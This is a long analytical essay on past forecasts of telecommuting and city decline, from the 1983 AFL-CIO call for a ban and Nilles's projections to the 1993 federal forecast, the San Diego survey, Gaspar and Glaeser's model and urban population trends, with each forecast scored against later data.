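In 1983 the AFL-CIO called on the US Labor Department to ban computer homework, meaning paid computer work done at home. The department had already restricted home production in seven trades, mostly connected with clothing, in the 1940s. Dennis Chamot and John Zalusky, both on the federation's staff, set out its case in "Use and Misuse of Workstations at Home", a chapter in the 1985 book. They noted that office work had changed so little for decades that a clerk from the 1950s would not have felt out of place in an office of the 1920s, but that it was now changing fast. According to the index published by National Academies Press, the chapter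 also refers to Lewis Hine, who photographed child labour in the early twentieth century.

The fear of new sweatshops rested on three conditions that clothing workers at home had faced: pay by the piece, more workers than jobs, and a workplace that inspectors could not easily see. Olson argued that exploitation tends to occur when piecework coincides with a surplus of workers. Nilles agreed that a surplus was most likely among secretaries and clerks, because computers were taking over much of their work. Nearly all secretaries and clerks were women, and they held about a third of all jobs. Some employers already used the home terminal as a time clock or paid bonuses to people who exceeded a standard output. Some also treated telecommuters as contractors or gave them fewer benefits than office staff.

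Nilles called the proposed ban "utterly unrealistic". He wrote that there was no known case of exploitation, that employees would demand telecommuting, and that sensible managers would not exploit them. He argued that unions should go after managers who did. He also warned that a ban could produce "telescabs", because employers could send clerical work by satellite to the Caribbean, India or South Korea. Computers could record how fast each person worked, and he suggested giving those records to any group that suspected abuse. He admitted, however, that a computer could not tell whether the person typing was the employee or a child.

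The lack of known cases was not very reassuring, because only a couple of dozen organisations had run trials, mostly with managers and professionals who had asked to take part. They could leave if an employer treated them badly, which a typist paid by the page often could not do. Nilles was right that work could move abroad, and much data entry later did, but lower overseas wages made this a risk even without a ban. The Labor Department never imposed the ban, so the law did not hold telecommuting back. Fear of unions may have had some effect, as it apparently did at the insurer in 1974.

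### What Nilles expected in 1985

Nilles ended the 1985 chapter with a forecast that he labelled as conjecture. He expected at least 80% of American households to have a computer by the turn of the century, but 51% had one in 2000. He also thought that within a decade telecommuters would work in many different ways, with most splitting their time between the office and either home or a local centre, and probably fewer than 10% working at home full time.

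His survey in 2000 found a full-time share of about 8%, close to the figure he had given in 1985. The share has since risen well past that, and in the SWAA nearly a third of the full-time employees who do any work at home are now fully remote. The local centres that he and his colleagues designed in 1974 never became common.

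## Official forecasts of telecommuting in the 1980s and 1990s

Government agencies kept commissioning telecommuting forecasts through the 1980s, mostly because they wanted fewer cars on the road. Nilles wrote one for the California Energy Commission in 1983, and the agency responsible for air quality in Los Angeles sponsored another in 1988. Demand for forecasts grew after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 and many regions had to limit traffic to reduce pollution.

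The forecasts mattered to people planning roads and railways. In a conference paper printed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Summary, Recommendations and Compendium of Papers*, Patricia Mokhtarian, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, quotes a 1995 message from a planner in Austin, Texas. Some residents were insisting that the city could do without a planned light rail line and wider roads because so many people would soon be telecommuting. The planner doubted this but had no reliable number to answer them with.

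### The 1993 federal forecast

Congress asked for such a number in 1992, and the result was the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993). The department started with the labour force, took the share who were information workers, and then estimated how many of those would telecommute. Some of the figures below are worked back from its percentages:

| Step | 1992 | 2002, low case | 2002, high case |
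|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | 128 million | 144 million | 144 million |
| Information workers, share of labour force | 56% | 59% | 59% |
| Information workers | 72 million | 85 million | 85 million |
| Share of them telecommuting | 2.8% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| Telecommuters | 2 million | 7.5 million | 15 million |

The first two steps add little to the forecast growth. If telecommuters had remained 2.8% of information workers, their number would have risen only from 2 million to 2.4 million. Nearly all the growth comes from a rise in this adoption rate, for which the department had the least evidence.

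For its high case, the department used a curve that Nilles had drawn in 1991. He expected exponential growth in the early 1990s, then a steadier rise of about 10% a year until 2010, and saturation around 2030. The curve gave 15 million telecommuters in 2002, or average growth of 22% a year for ten years. The department thought this might be unrealistic, so it halved the total to get a low case of 7.5 million, or 14% a year. It had no separate evidence for the halving.

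The department pointed to the personal computer as evidence that such growth was possible. The number of computers in workplaces rose 16-fold between 1981 and 1988, or nearly 50% a year, which makes 22% look cautious. But a firm could give one employee a computer without changing anyone else's routine, while an employee who stayed at home changed the working day of a manager and several colleagues. The department conceded that computers and telecommuting were "not directly comparable", but still took computers as a sign of how fast an innovation can spread.

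It also cited a survey by LINK Resources, a market research firm, in which the number of employees telecommuting in their regular jobs rose from 0.44 million in 1990 to 2.36 million in 1992. The survey covered about 2,500 households a year. In 1991 it found 176 telecommuters, from which the firm estimated a total of 5.5 million. At that ratio, the 1990 figure of 0.44 million would be based on about 14 people, so the fivefold increase is weak evidence of a trend.

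The starting figure of 2 million was uncertain too. Access Magazine's 1993 article *Telecommuting* gives LINK's 1992 estimate as 3.9 million salaried employees. The firm's own fact sheet gave 4.2 million, or 6.6 million with contract workers, and its research director later explained that 1.8 million of the 4.2 million were moonlighting. The department's 2 million is close to the 2.4 million left after removing them, which was a sensible choice for a study of commuting.

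The department listed seven conditions that a person must meet to work at home, among them a suitable job, a willing employer, a willing supervisor and a quiet place to work. It wrote that each would "filter out a portion" of the possible telecommuters and that the combined effect was likely to be substantial. But its calculation did not include a number for any of the seven, so the table had no step for assuming, for example, that half of employers would refuse and that half of the remaining supervisors would too.

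### The driving it was meant to save

The department also expected telecommuters to work away from the office three or four days a week in 2002, up from one or two in 1992. It expected half of them to be using telework centres, the local offices that Nilles had been recommending since the 1970s, up from 1%.

On these assumptions, telecommuting would save 20 million to 40 million barrels of petrol in 2002. At the fuel economy the department used, that is roughly 18 billion to 35 billion miles of driving, or 0.75% to 1.5% of all the car travel it expected. Telecommuters would also save 0.8 billion to 1.7 billion hours of their own time. The department assumed that driving would keep growing by 3.7% a year, so even the high estimate would have offset less than five months of growth.

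The department's forecast left out two effects that could have changed the result substantially. During the 1984 Olympics, Los Angeles cut traffic by only 7% but congestion by 60%, so removing a few cars might help everyone still on the road. However, emptier roads might also attract people who had been taking the bus or carpooling, which could erase the savings. The department judged that any average figure for these effects would mislead. It was honest about this, but readers who wanted a single number could easily miss the omission.

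Other official and commercial forecasts went further. The Department of Energy estimated in 1994 that telecommuting could eliminate the need for 7,300 to 11,200 lane-miles of main roads in the largest American cities by 2010, saving $13 billion to $20 billion. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little assumed in 1991 that telecommunications would replace 10–20% of some kinds of travel, and calculated that this would prevent 1.6 million accidents.

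### Three million or eleven million?

Mokhtarian, Salomon and Choo (2005), in *Measuring the measurable*, collected counts that can be used to score the 1993 forecast. The strictest, from the 2001 Current Population Survey, is 3.4 million employees who worked at home at least once a week under a formal arrangement to be paid for it. This is less than half the forecast's low case. In the 2000 census, 3% of employed people, including farmers and the self-employed, worked mainly at home, the same share as in 1990.

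The loosest usable count, which includes anyone who worked at home during business hours at least one day a month, leads to the opposite conclusion. Surveys using it found that 10–12% of the workforce worked at home in 1998. The department's highest forecast was 10.4% for 2002, so on this measure it came true about four years early. Mokhtarian and colleagues put the comparable number for 2001 at 10 million to 12 million people, in the middle of the department's range.

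Neither count can be fairly compared with the department's forecast. The strict count leaves out people who telecommuted informally, which was common. The loose count includes people who worked from home only one Friday a month, whereas the department expected three or four days a week. There are two better ways to compare.

In the LINK surveys, 6.6 million employees and contract workers telecommuted in 1992, and the nearest equivalent for 2001 is 10 million to 12 million. That is an increase of 50–80% in nine years, or 5–7% a year, against a forecast of 14–22%. The series is imperfect, because several firms ran the surveys and the minimum of one day a month was introduced only around 1994. This would make growth look a little slower than it was, but it can't explain a gap this large. Most of the growth came early, and the number stayed at around 10 million or 11 million from 1997 to 2001.

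The other way to check the forecast is to count days worked at home. Eight studies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s found that telecommuters worked at home an average of 1.2 days a week. If 10 million to 12 million people did that in 2001, they worked 12 million to 14 million days a week at home. The department's low case implies at least 22 million days a week, and its high case at least 45 million. So even on the loosest definition of a telecommuter, telecommuting in 2001 was less than two-thirds of the low case.

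The forecast for telework centres implied that between 3.8 million and 7.5 million people would be working in them by 2002, but the true number was probably in the hundreds. A centre needed one or more employers to pay for a building before anyone could use it, whereas working at home required little investment from anyone.

The driving forecast looks better at first. Choo, Mokhtarian and Salomon (2005) modelled how much Americans drove from 1966 to 1999, using economic activity, the price and supply of transport, and the make-up of the population. They then tested whether the number of telecommuters explained any of the remaining variation between 1988 and 1999. They concluded that telecommuting cut annual driving by 0.8% or less, which is about the department's low case.

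Twelve annual observations are not many for detecting an effect that small. The match is also partly due to errors that cancelled out, since telecommuters stayed at home on fewer days than the department expected but lived much further from work. The department's fuel figures imply a round trip of about 20 miles, close to the average commute, while Mokhtarian put the round trip of actual telecommuters in the 1990s at 47 miles.

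### Nilles's curve to 2030

Nilles had been more optimistic in 1988, when he forecast 21.2 million telecommuters by 1995, about 28% of information workers. The loosest surveys for 1995 found 8.5 million. The 1991 curve that the department adopted put the growth later, with 15 million telecommuters in 2002, but still projected that 60–70% of information workers would telecommute by 2030.

If information workers are 59% of the workforce, as the department expected for 2002, that comes to between 35% and 41% of all workers. In the SWAA, 38% of full-time employees worked at home at least one day a week in the year to August 2026. With four years to go, the forecast seems almost exactly right.

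The comparison is only approximate. The SWAA figure leaves out part-time and self-employed workers, and its online panel may overrepresent remote workers. Nilles's telecommuters included people who worked at centres as well as at home. Nobody has measured the share of information workers in 2026 by the old method, and a share of 65% instead of 59% would raise his range to between 39% and 46%. Still, any reasonable adjustment leaves the forecast much closer to the truth than most people would have thought in 2019.

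The forecast growth path was wrong for almost the whole period, and a planner who relied on it in 1995 would have been badly misled for 25 years. Growth of 10% a year from 15 million in 2002 would have produced about 32 million telecommuters by 2010, a fifth of the labour force, and growth would then have slowed. The actual number had levelled off before 2001, and most of the rise came within a few weeks in 2020.

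Nilles seems to have judged correctly how many people would telecommute once their employers allowed it. His model didn't explain when employers would allow it, so he assumed that telecommuting would grow along the S-shaped curve that many new products follow. He called the projections speculative and wrote that it was "not possible to make definitive forecasts" so early in the growth of telecommuting.

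### Why the forecasts fell

Forecasts of how much driving telecommuting would save became smaller from the late 1970s onwards. Tal fitted a straight line to the 12 forecasts since 1977 in his review, and the year of publication alone accounts for about 62% of the variation. Including the National Academy of Engineering's 1969 estimate lowers this to 39%. Tal reasonably excludes that estimate because it used data from the 1950s, but the decline is less consistent than the first figure suggests. The forecasts also cover different places and target years, with some for California and others for the whole country.

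His explanation is that the forecasters were answering different questions. The early ones asked who could telecommute and assumed the maximum for every other factor. In 1978 Obermann, an analyst at the MITRE Corporation, described his estimate for a federal commission as "Not so much forecast as a statement of potential". Later forecasters used the same method but often left out this warning.

In the 1980s forecasters began to offer low, middle and high scenarios. They still assumed that nearly everyone who could telecommute eventually would, and the scenarios differed mainly in how soon that would happen. Tal suspects that officials tended to pick the middle scenario as the most likely, even if the forecaster thought all three equally probable.

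By the 1990s researchers had enough surveys and pilot projects to ask who wanted to telecommute, who would do it and how often. Tal checked each forecast against ten such questions. By his count, the Transportation Department's 1993 forecast gave numbers for seven, including who wanted to telecommute, although it used one adoption rate for both who wanted to and who would. It left out any extra trips that telecommuters or other drivers might make. In 1998 Mokhtarian became the first to give numbers for all ten, and she found one of the smallest effects.

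Early doubters offered no figures of their own to counter such numbers, as with the 1969 estimate. One wrote in 1977 that telecommunications was unlikely to replace travel, but had no model to support this. When a policy paper contains a table of possible savings and a paragraph of doubts, readers will usually remember the table.

Tal also interviewed nine of the forecasters. He had expected some to have no prior view of telecommuting, but each was either an optimist or a sceptic. He thinks their prior views affected which questions they asked, and he treats deliberate bias as a separate matter. His hypothesis that early forecasts of this kind are almost bound to be too high rests on a single policy, and he measured the trend in the forecasts without checking each against the outcome. The counts for 2001 support him for the period he covers, but not for the longer run, because the high early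 estimates of who could work at home turned out closer to what happened after 2020 than the careful later ones.

### The preferred impossible alternative

The best evidence on the gap between wanting to telecommute and doing it comes from Mokhtarian and Salomon's *Modeling the Choice of Telecommuting 2* (1996). In December 1992 they sent a questionnaire to 1,416 employees of the City of San Diego, which had run a telecommuting programme for nearly three years, and received 628 usable responses. The questions covered how much employees would like to telecommute if nothing about their work prevented it, and how much they already did.

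About 88% of the sample wanted to work from home at least some of the time, and 13% did. Mokhtarian and Salomon then looked for three obstacles that would rule it out. About 4% had never heard of telecommuting, 44% said their job was unsuitable, and 51% had a manager who would not allow it or who they thought would refuse. At least one of these obstacles applied to 68% of the sample.

They described telecommuting as a "preferred impossible alternative" for the largest group, 57% of the sample. These employees wanted to telecommute but faced at least one of the three obstacles. An ordinary model of choice assumes that people pick what they prefer from the options they have, so it would wrongly count these employees as having decided against telecommuting. An opinion poll would wrongly count them as likely to take it up.

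Removing the three obstacles would not have been enough, because another 18% of the sample wanted to telecommute and faced none of them, yet still went to the office every day. Of these, 28% said the main reason was a lack of resources, 21% had never really thought about it, and 13% said nobody had offered or discussed it. Only 12% thought the disadvantages outweighed the advantages. Many of these people seem likely to have agreed to telecommute if asked.

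The sample was not typical of the American workforce. The researchers chose six of the city's 27 departments, favouring those with many telecommuters or suitable jobs. People who wanted to telecommute were also more likely to answer a long questionnaire about it. To test the effect of this, Mokhtarian and Salomon assumed that everyone who failed to reply had no wish to telecommute. The share who wanted to telecommute then falls from 88% to 39%, the share who did so from 13% to about 6%, and the "preferred impossible" group, who wanted to but could not, from 57% to 25%. The true figures for those departments must lie between these two sets. Even in the lower set, more than four people wanted to telecommute but could not for every one who did.

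About 95% of the sample were information workers, but 44% said their job could not be done from home, at least for the time being. Mokhtarian and Salomon therefore warned that forecasters who treated all information workers as potential telecommuters, as the 1993 calculation did in its second step, could seriously overestimate the total. They thought telecommuting was possible for at most a quarter of the workforce.

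This part of the argument has held up less well. People reported what their jobs allowed with the equipment, paper files and office habits of 1992. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey for 2024–25, nearly 37% of wage and salary workers could work at home. Whether a job can be done at home depends partly on how the employer organises it.

### A chain of fractions

Mokhtarian put these findings into a forecast by multiplying a series of fractions. The method appears in Mokhtarian (1998), in *A Synthetic Approach to Estimating the Impacts of Telecommuting on Travel*, and the conference paper quoted earlier sets out the same calculation. She begins with everyone who has a job, then asks what share could telecommute, what share of those want to, what share of those do, and how often. The result is the proportion of workers who are telecommuting on any given day. Further steps turn that into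 miles:

| Step | Base case (1990s) | Future case |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who could telecommute | 16% | 30% |
| Of those, who want to | 50% | 50% |
| Of those, who do | 76% | 76% |
| Telecommuters, share of workforce | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| Share of the working week spent telecommuting | 24% | 24% |
| Telecommuting on a given day | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Average round trip to work | 47 miles | 27 miles |
| Cut in household driving | 1.1% | 1.0% |
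| Cut after extra trips by telecommuters and others | 0.54% | 0.45% |

The 24% is 1.2 days out of five. To convert people into miles, Mokhtarian also assumed that 72% of telecommuting days took a car off the road, since some telecommuters would otherwise have shared a car or taken a bus, and some still went in for part of the day. The last row shows the result if other drivers used half the road space that telecommuters freed.

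In the future case, nearly twice as many people can telecommute, but the saving in driving does not grow. The first people to telecommute were those with the longest journeys, so later ones would each save fewer miles. Growth in telecommuting therefore mattered much less for traffic than official forecasts had implied, whatever the adoption rate.

Mokhtarian presented the numbers as an illustration. The 6.1% of workers in the base case matches an earlier estimate for California in 1991, but she had also worked on that estimate, so the match is probably not an independent test. She also warned that the fractions may be related. For example, people who are able to telecommute may be keener on it than others, and ignoring such relationships could make the result far too high or far too low.

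The forecast's main advantage over the 1993 one was that its method made it easy to criticise. Anyone who thought that managers would become more willing to allow telecommuting could change one fraction and recalculate the result. The forecast was also about right for the 1990s. Surveys that counted telecommuters loosely found that 10–12% of workers telecommuted, for an average of 1.2 days a week. This implies that 2–3% were telecommuting on an average day, and the stricter surveys imply less.

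Mokhtarian's future case, which she did not date, was too low. She guessed that 30% of workers would be able to telecommute, close to the 29% who government statisticians found could work at home in 2017–18. But she underestimated how many of them would do so and how often. Today the share of full-time employees who work at home at least one day a week is about as large as the share of employees who can, so almost everyone who can does. Her fractions for how many would want to and choose to imply that only 38% of those able to telecommute would. Those who work at home do so for about two-thirds of the week on average, while she assumed 24%. Correcting these two figures makes her result about seven times larger, and the rest of the gap comes from the rise in the number of people who can work at home.

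She had taken her values from people whose colleagues and managers nearly all worked in the office. Such people might well have chosen to work at home one day a week, or not at all. When colleagues began working at home at the same time in 2020, the share of people who wanted to do so, the share who chose to, and how often they did it all rose together. A method that treats these as separate facts about individuals cannot easily predict that.

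### The sceptics' case

Mokhtarian wrote in Scientific American's *Now That Travel Can Be Virtual, Will Congestion Virtually Disappear?* (1997) that she had been optimistic about telecommuting when she began studying it 15 years earlier. She now thought that no more than 2% of workers telecommuted on a given day. About half of those who tried it gave up within a year or so, and the growth in American driving far exceeded any driving they saved. She still thought telecommuting was worth promoting for its benefits to workers and employers. Handy and Mokhtarian (1996), in *The Future of Telecommuting*, had also called its future promising for the most part, though actual levels seemed to be rising slowly.

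Ilan Salomon, a geographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Mokhtarian's co-author on the San Diego survey, examined why so many forecasts had been too high. In *Technological change and social forecasting* (1998), he blamed the appeal of telecommuting combined with the interests of those promoting it. Telecommuting promised to reduce traffic, pollution, office costs and family stress, so many groups had reasons to hope for it. Forecasters also focused heavily on technology and too little on the social changes that would decide whether people used it.

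The management writer Peter Drucker said in 1989 that "commuting to office work is obsolete" and expected it to disappear within 20 years everywhere in the developed world except Japan. In 1999 the statistician Norman Nie predicted that at least a quarter of American workers would be telecommuters or home office workers by 2005. Both were well known, and other writers repeated such predictions until they became conventional wisdom. Journalists and academics may have been especially ready to believe them because their own work is easy to do at home.

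Mokhtarian and colleagues also describe surveys by a trade association, the International Telework Association and Council, that found 19.6 million teleworkers in 1999 and, under a stricter definition, 16.5 million in 2000. The association then applied the 2000 survey's growth rate to the 1999 total, which gave 23.6 million. A later document on its website reported that figure without mentioning the 16.5 million. The researchers suggest, as a cynical reading, that the sponsors did not want to publish a fall.

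Interests can't be the whole explanation, since the 1993 forecast came from a department that repeatedly said how uncertain it was and halved its own source's estimate. Salomon's second criticism fits that forecast better. The department described the social obstacles well, but it calculated its forecast from the spread of computers and a curve. Salomon wanted forecasters to model how individuals choose among their options, as he and Mokhtarian had begun doing in San Diego. This would have improved forecasts for the following twenty years, but it would have helped less with 2020, when employers and governments changed everyone's options at the same time.

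Other sceptics wrote for a general audience and relied more on judgement than data. The best known was the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had become famous for tracking down a computer hacker. In a 1995 *Newsweek* essay he dismissed the idea of telecommuting workers, along with online shopping and electronic newspapers, mainly because networks lacked human contact. He was right about telecommuting for 25 years but soon wrong about shopping and newspapers, although he had used much the same argument for all three. One person can start buying books online without anyone else changing their habits, but an office worker who wanted to work from home in 1995 usually needed a manager to agree.

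## Predictions that cities would decline, 1980 to 2019

In 1994 the technology writer George Gilder wrote in *National Review* that "great cities will hollow out" as their most talented people withdrew to "rural redoubts" and dealt with the world electronically, according to a database of predictions at Elon University. A year later he called cities "leftover baggage from the industrial era" and predicted their death, according to Moss. He gave no date or number, so it is impossible to measure exactly how wrong he was. But over the next 25 years graduates gathered in New York, San Francisco and Boston, and paid very high rents to live there.

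In 1989 Peter Drucker forecast that commuting to offices would end within 20 years, except perhaps in Japan, because "office work, rather than office workers, will do the traveling". In *People, Work, and the Future of the City*, he pointed to companies that had already begun moving office work. Citibank, for example, cleared cheques in upstate New York and Delaware and was moving its data processing to suburban New Jersey. He was right about these examples, but they were all back offices, which process records and payments and rarely deal with customers face to face. When his deadline passed in 2009, most office workers in the developed world were still commuting.

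Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, gave the idea its best-known name in *The Death of Distance* (1997). According to Cuberes (2013), in *Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?*, one of the book's claims was that workers would no longer need to be attached to a city to do their jobs. The book was less close to Gilder's view than its title suggests, because Cairncross expected cities to lose offices but remain places for entertainment and culture. Before 2020, nobody could test whether cities would keep that role without offices, because the offices had not left.

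In his 1982 bestseller *Megatrends*, John Naisbitt made forecasts by looking for shifts already under way and assuming that they would continue. In *Excerpts from Megatrends* (Naisbitt, 1982), he wrote that information jobs had grown from about 17% of all jobs in 1950 to more than 60%, so the information society had already arrived. Ten years later the Department of Transportation put the share at only 56%. Small towns and rural areas had grown faster than big cities in the 1970s, and he took this as part of a lasting decentralisation.

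Naisbitt did not expect people to work at home, though. In an interview reproduced in Afflictor's *Now It’s What’s In Your Head, It’s Information*, he said that Toffler's electronic cottage "won't go very far because people want to be with people" and that there would be "no end to office meetings". That was a good forecast of the next few decades. People could therefore expect cities to thin out without believing in telecommuting.

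### The 1970s as a guide to the future

The rural trend that Naisbitt extended had already turned by the time his book appeared. *The Revival of Rural America* (Johnson, Beale and colleagues, 1998) reports that the rural population grew 14% in the 1970s, after people had been leaving for most of a century. Then a farm crisis and factory closures hit the countryside, and during the 1980s more people moved out than in. Growth returned in the 1990s, and the population rose 5.9% between 1990 and 1996. The paper viewed the 1980s as the exception, but said it was too soon to tell whether the revival would last. The revival faded, and the rural population fell slightly between 2010 and 2020.

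Much of the growth in the 1990s also had little to do with telecommunications. One Kansas county recovered when a chocolate maker opened a factory with about 600 jobs. A county in Tennessee gained a prison with more than 1,000 inmates, whom the census counts as residents. Retirees moved to lakes and mountains. Professionals who used the new technology to work far from a city were one of many groups that contributed to the growth.

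The losses in the cities were just as real. According to Glaeser and Ponzetto (2010), in *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, the United States had 20 cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, and 17 of them had shrunk by 1980. New York lost more than 800,000 people in the 1970s alone, about a tenth of its population, and came close to bankruptcy. Someone writing about the future of cities in 1980 had good reason to be gloomy. Census counts, in millions, show what happened next:

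| City | 1970 | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 7.89 | 7.07 | 8.01 | 8.80 |
| Chicago | 3.37 | 3.01 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Detroit | 1.51 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| San Francisco | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Boston | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Cleveland | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The 2020 census recorded where people lived on 1 April, before many of them had moved because of the pandemic. By that count, anyone who extended the trend of the 1970s was right about Detroit, Cleveland and Chicago and wrong about the other three cities. Even Chicago is a doubtful success, because its metropolitan area grew by 13% between 1970 and 2000 while the city shrank.

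The difference between the cities that did well and those that did badly was mostly manufacturing, which fell from 33.7% of American jobs in 1950 to 17.4% in 1990, according to City Journal's *Why Economists Still Like Cities*. In Wayne County, which contains Detroit, manufacturing's share of all pay fell from 55% in 1977 to 20% in 2002. In Manhattan, finance, insurance and real estate together accounted for 23% of pay in 1977, and finance and insurance alone accounted for nearly 40% in 2002. The average Wayne County worker earned slightly more than the average Manhattan worker in 1977 but less than 60% as much in 2002.

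Glaeser and Ponzetto argue that cheaper communication contributed to both the decline of some cities and the success of others. Once executives could run a factory from a distance, they moved it somewhere cheaper, which hurt manufacturing cities. But new ideas became more valuable because firms could make the resulting products at lower cost, which helped cities where people developed ideas, since those people benefit from being near each other. Pool had noticed something similar about the telephone, which let managers leave the factory and gather downtown. The two economists built their model to explain a divergence that had already happened, and they call their evidence suggestive. Still, the model explains how the same fall in communication costs could hurt one city and help another, which forecasts of a general decline could not.

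### Gaspar and Glaeser's model

Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser, economists at Stanford and Harvard, had already challenged the death-of-cities argument at its height. In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (1996, published in a journal in 1998), they asked whether electronic contact replaces meetings or leads to more of them.

In their model, each person can work alone or start a joint project with someone else. The two learn how good the match is only after making contact. They then decide whether to continue, whether to do so electronically or in person, and how much effort to put in. The value of the project is θ × f(i), where θ is the quality of the match and i is the intensity of the interaction. More intensity always raises the value, but each increase adds less than the one before.

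In Gaspar and Glaeser's model, spending t hours on electronic contact produces an intensity of β_E × t. Spending t hours on a meeting produces β_F × (t − t_F), where t_F is the fixed time needed to set up the meeting, mainly travel. They assume that β_F is larger than β_E, so an hour together achieves more than an hour on the telephone. As a result, people drop poor matches, pursue middling ones electronically and travel only for the best. Cities matter because living close together reduces t_F.

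When electronic contact improves (β_E rises), a match must be better to justify a trip, so some relationships that used to involve meetings become electronic. The average contact also becomes more valuable, so more people start joint projects, and some of those turn out to be good enough to justify meetings. The total number of meetings can therefore rise or fall.

A small example shows what decides it. Suppose that f(i) is twice the square root of i and that an hour costs one unit. Writing q for θ squared, the most a person can gain from a match is β_E × q electronically and β_F × q − t_F in person. Let q be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and set β_F at 4, t_F at 12 and β_E at 1. A meeting is then worth 4q − 12 and a telephone relationship is worth q. The two are equal when q is 4, so 60% of contacts lead to meetings. (Nobody drops a contact entirely in this version, since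 even a brief call is worth something.)

Now let e-mail double β_E to 2. The two options are equal when q is 6, so only 40% of contacts lead to meetings. Whether there are more meetings overall depends on how many new contacts people make:

| | Before e-mail | After, few new contacts | After, many new contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts made | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| Share that lead to meetings | 60% | 40% | 40% |
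| Relationships pursued in person | 60 | 48 | 72 |
| Relationships pursued electronically | 40 | 72 | 108 |

Meetings increase only if the number of contacts grows by more than half. That is a lot of growth to expect when the average contact has become only about 12% more valuable, rising from 10.4 units to 11.6. Contacts would grow that much only if many people had been nearly undecided between working alone and working with someone. If meetings are measured by hours spent together instead of by the number of relationships that involve them, the required growth falls to about 31%, because the relationships that still involve meetings are the best ones, and people spend the most time on those.

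The model is also of limited use for forecasting whether a given employee will work remotely on a given day, because only new relationships lead to extra meetings in the model. Colleagues on an existing team already know each other, so better electronic contact can only reduce the time they spend together. The model is therefore compatible with a thriving city whose residents work at home for much of the week.

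### How good was the evidence?

Gaspar and Glaeser's evidence came largely from the telephone. In the mid-1970s, more than 40% of American calls went to places within two miles of the caller, and more than 75% to places within six. In Japan, prefectures (the main administrative areas) that were further apart exchanged fewer and shorter calls. Business travel had also risen over the previous 15 years, as communications improved.

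None of this evidence is strong, partly because it has other possible explanations. People who live near each other tend to have more in common, as the two economists acknowledged. Most American households in the 1970s paid a flat rate for local calls and by the minute for long-distance ones, and airline deregulation made business trips cheaper. More importantly, people's tendency to phone those they can easily meet does not show that better phones lead to more meetings.

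They concluded cautiously that better telecommunications might make cities and meetings more valuable, and at the least would do little to replace them. Others were less cautious. Slate later cited them for the claim that e-mail and mobile phones are not substitutes for meeting "at all", on the grounds that a quick message is enough to invite a group of friends for a drink. Messages do lead to meetings like that, but people also replace some meetings with e-mail.

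Studies of the internet up to 2019 had similar difficulties. Cuberes measured internet traffic between pairs of cities in 2008 and found that it fell with distance, which suggests that people are in touch online mostly with those they can also meet. But the data cover only 70 of the busiest routes and include all traffic on them, so a search answered by a distant server counts the same as a message to a friend. Cuberes also reviews Canadian research that points the other way. In one survey, heavy internet users spent less time in person with family and friends. In another, distance generally made no difference to how often people e-mailed each other, except that those more than 3,000 miles apart e-mailed more.

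Büchel and von Ehrlich's *Cities and the Structure of Social Interactions* (2017) has a better design, because it studied mobile phone calls when travel times changed for reasons unrelated to who wanted to talk to whom. It found that distance greatly reduced calls, so people also call more when meeting becomes easier. Gaspar and Glaeser's argument depends on the reverse, that people meet more when calling becomes easier. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

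Ioannides and colleagues' *The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007) compared countries and found robust evidence that more telephone lines per person made city sizes more equal, which means that economic activity was more spread out. The evidence for the internet was weaker but went in the same direction. Cuberes cites this work for the opposite view, apparently because the abstract describes city sizes as "more concentrated", meaning more similar.

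The economist Jed Kolko, then at Harvard, reported in the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997) that e-mail use was highest in the largest cities, even among people with the same education. Yet between 1985 and 1993 the industries that used e-mail most, such as insurance and data processing, moved jobs from large cities to smaller ones, though not to the countryside. Kolko attributed this pattern to people in cities hearing about any new technology first, including one that will later weaken the advantage of living there. He expected jobs to become less concentrated in a few large cities.

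Both this evidence and the population figures rule out the rapid flight from cities that Gilder expected, but they do not show that the internet helped cities. New York and San Francisco grew during the internet's first 25 years, but they might have grown without it, since finance and software were expanding anyway.

### The work that did leave

The most careful forecast of the period, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Technological Reshaping of Metropolitan America* (1995), distinguished between types of work. The office, a research agency of the US Congress, expected that over the next 10 to 20 years routine work would leave expensive city centres for suburbs and medium-sized cities, while complex work that depended on meetings would stay. It also expected no rural renaissance like that of the 1970s.

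By 1995 many organisations were using telecommunications to have office work done at a distance. Citibank ran its credit card operations from Sioux Falls, South Dakota (Drucker had placed them in North Dakota). Omaha and San Antonio had become centres for telephone sales. When a sorting machine in Washington could not read the address on a letter, it sent a picture to Greensboro, North Carolina, where wages were lower, and a worker there typed in the address. A Philadelphia travel agency moved 200 reservations jobs to the small town of Linton, North Dakota.

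Moves to places as small as Linton were rare, however. Computers let companies serve the whole country from a few large offices, and they usually kept offices in bigger places, where they could find enough staff. The insurer Aetna cut its claims centres from 55 to 22, and nearly all those it closed were in smaller cities. Although the technology let firms locate anywhere, it also gave them a reason to leave small towns, the reverse of what Gilder and Naisbitt imagined.

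Most of the movement was within metropolitan areas. The suburbs held 57% of American office space by the mid-1990s, up from 25% in 1970. Peter Gordon and Harry Richardson of the University of Southern California argued in 1997 that telecommunications were speeding up the spread of cities that cars had begun, and that future cities would be "anything but compact". Their forecast matched where most Americans went on to live much better than predictions of the death of cities did, though the dense centres of New York and Boston also grew.

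The congressional study wrongly expected companies' search for cheaper locations to narrow the cost differences between regions. It also expected older, expensive metropolitan areas to struggle. That was true of Cleveland but not of New York or Boston, where costs were high because of how much firms would pay to be there. Glaeser noted in *City Air Still Makes You Free* (2011) that workers in five postal districts of Midtown Manhattan together earned more than everyone in Oregon, or everyone in Nevada.

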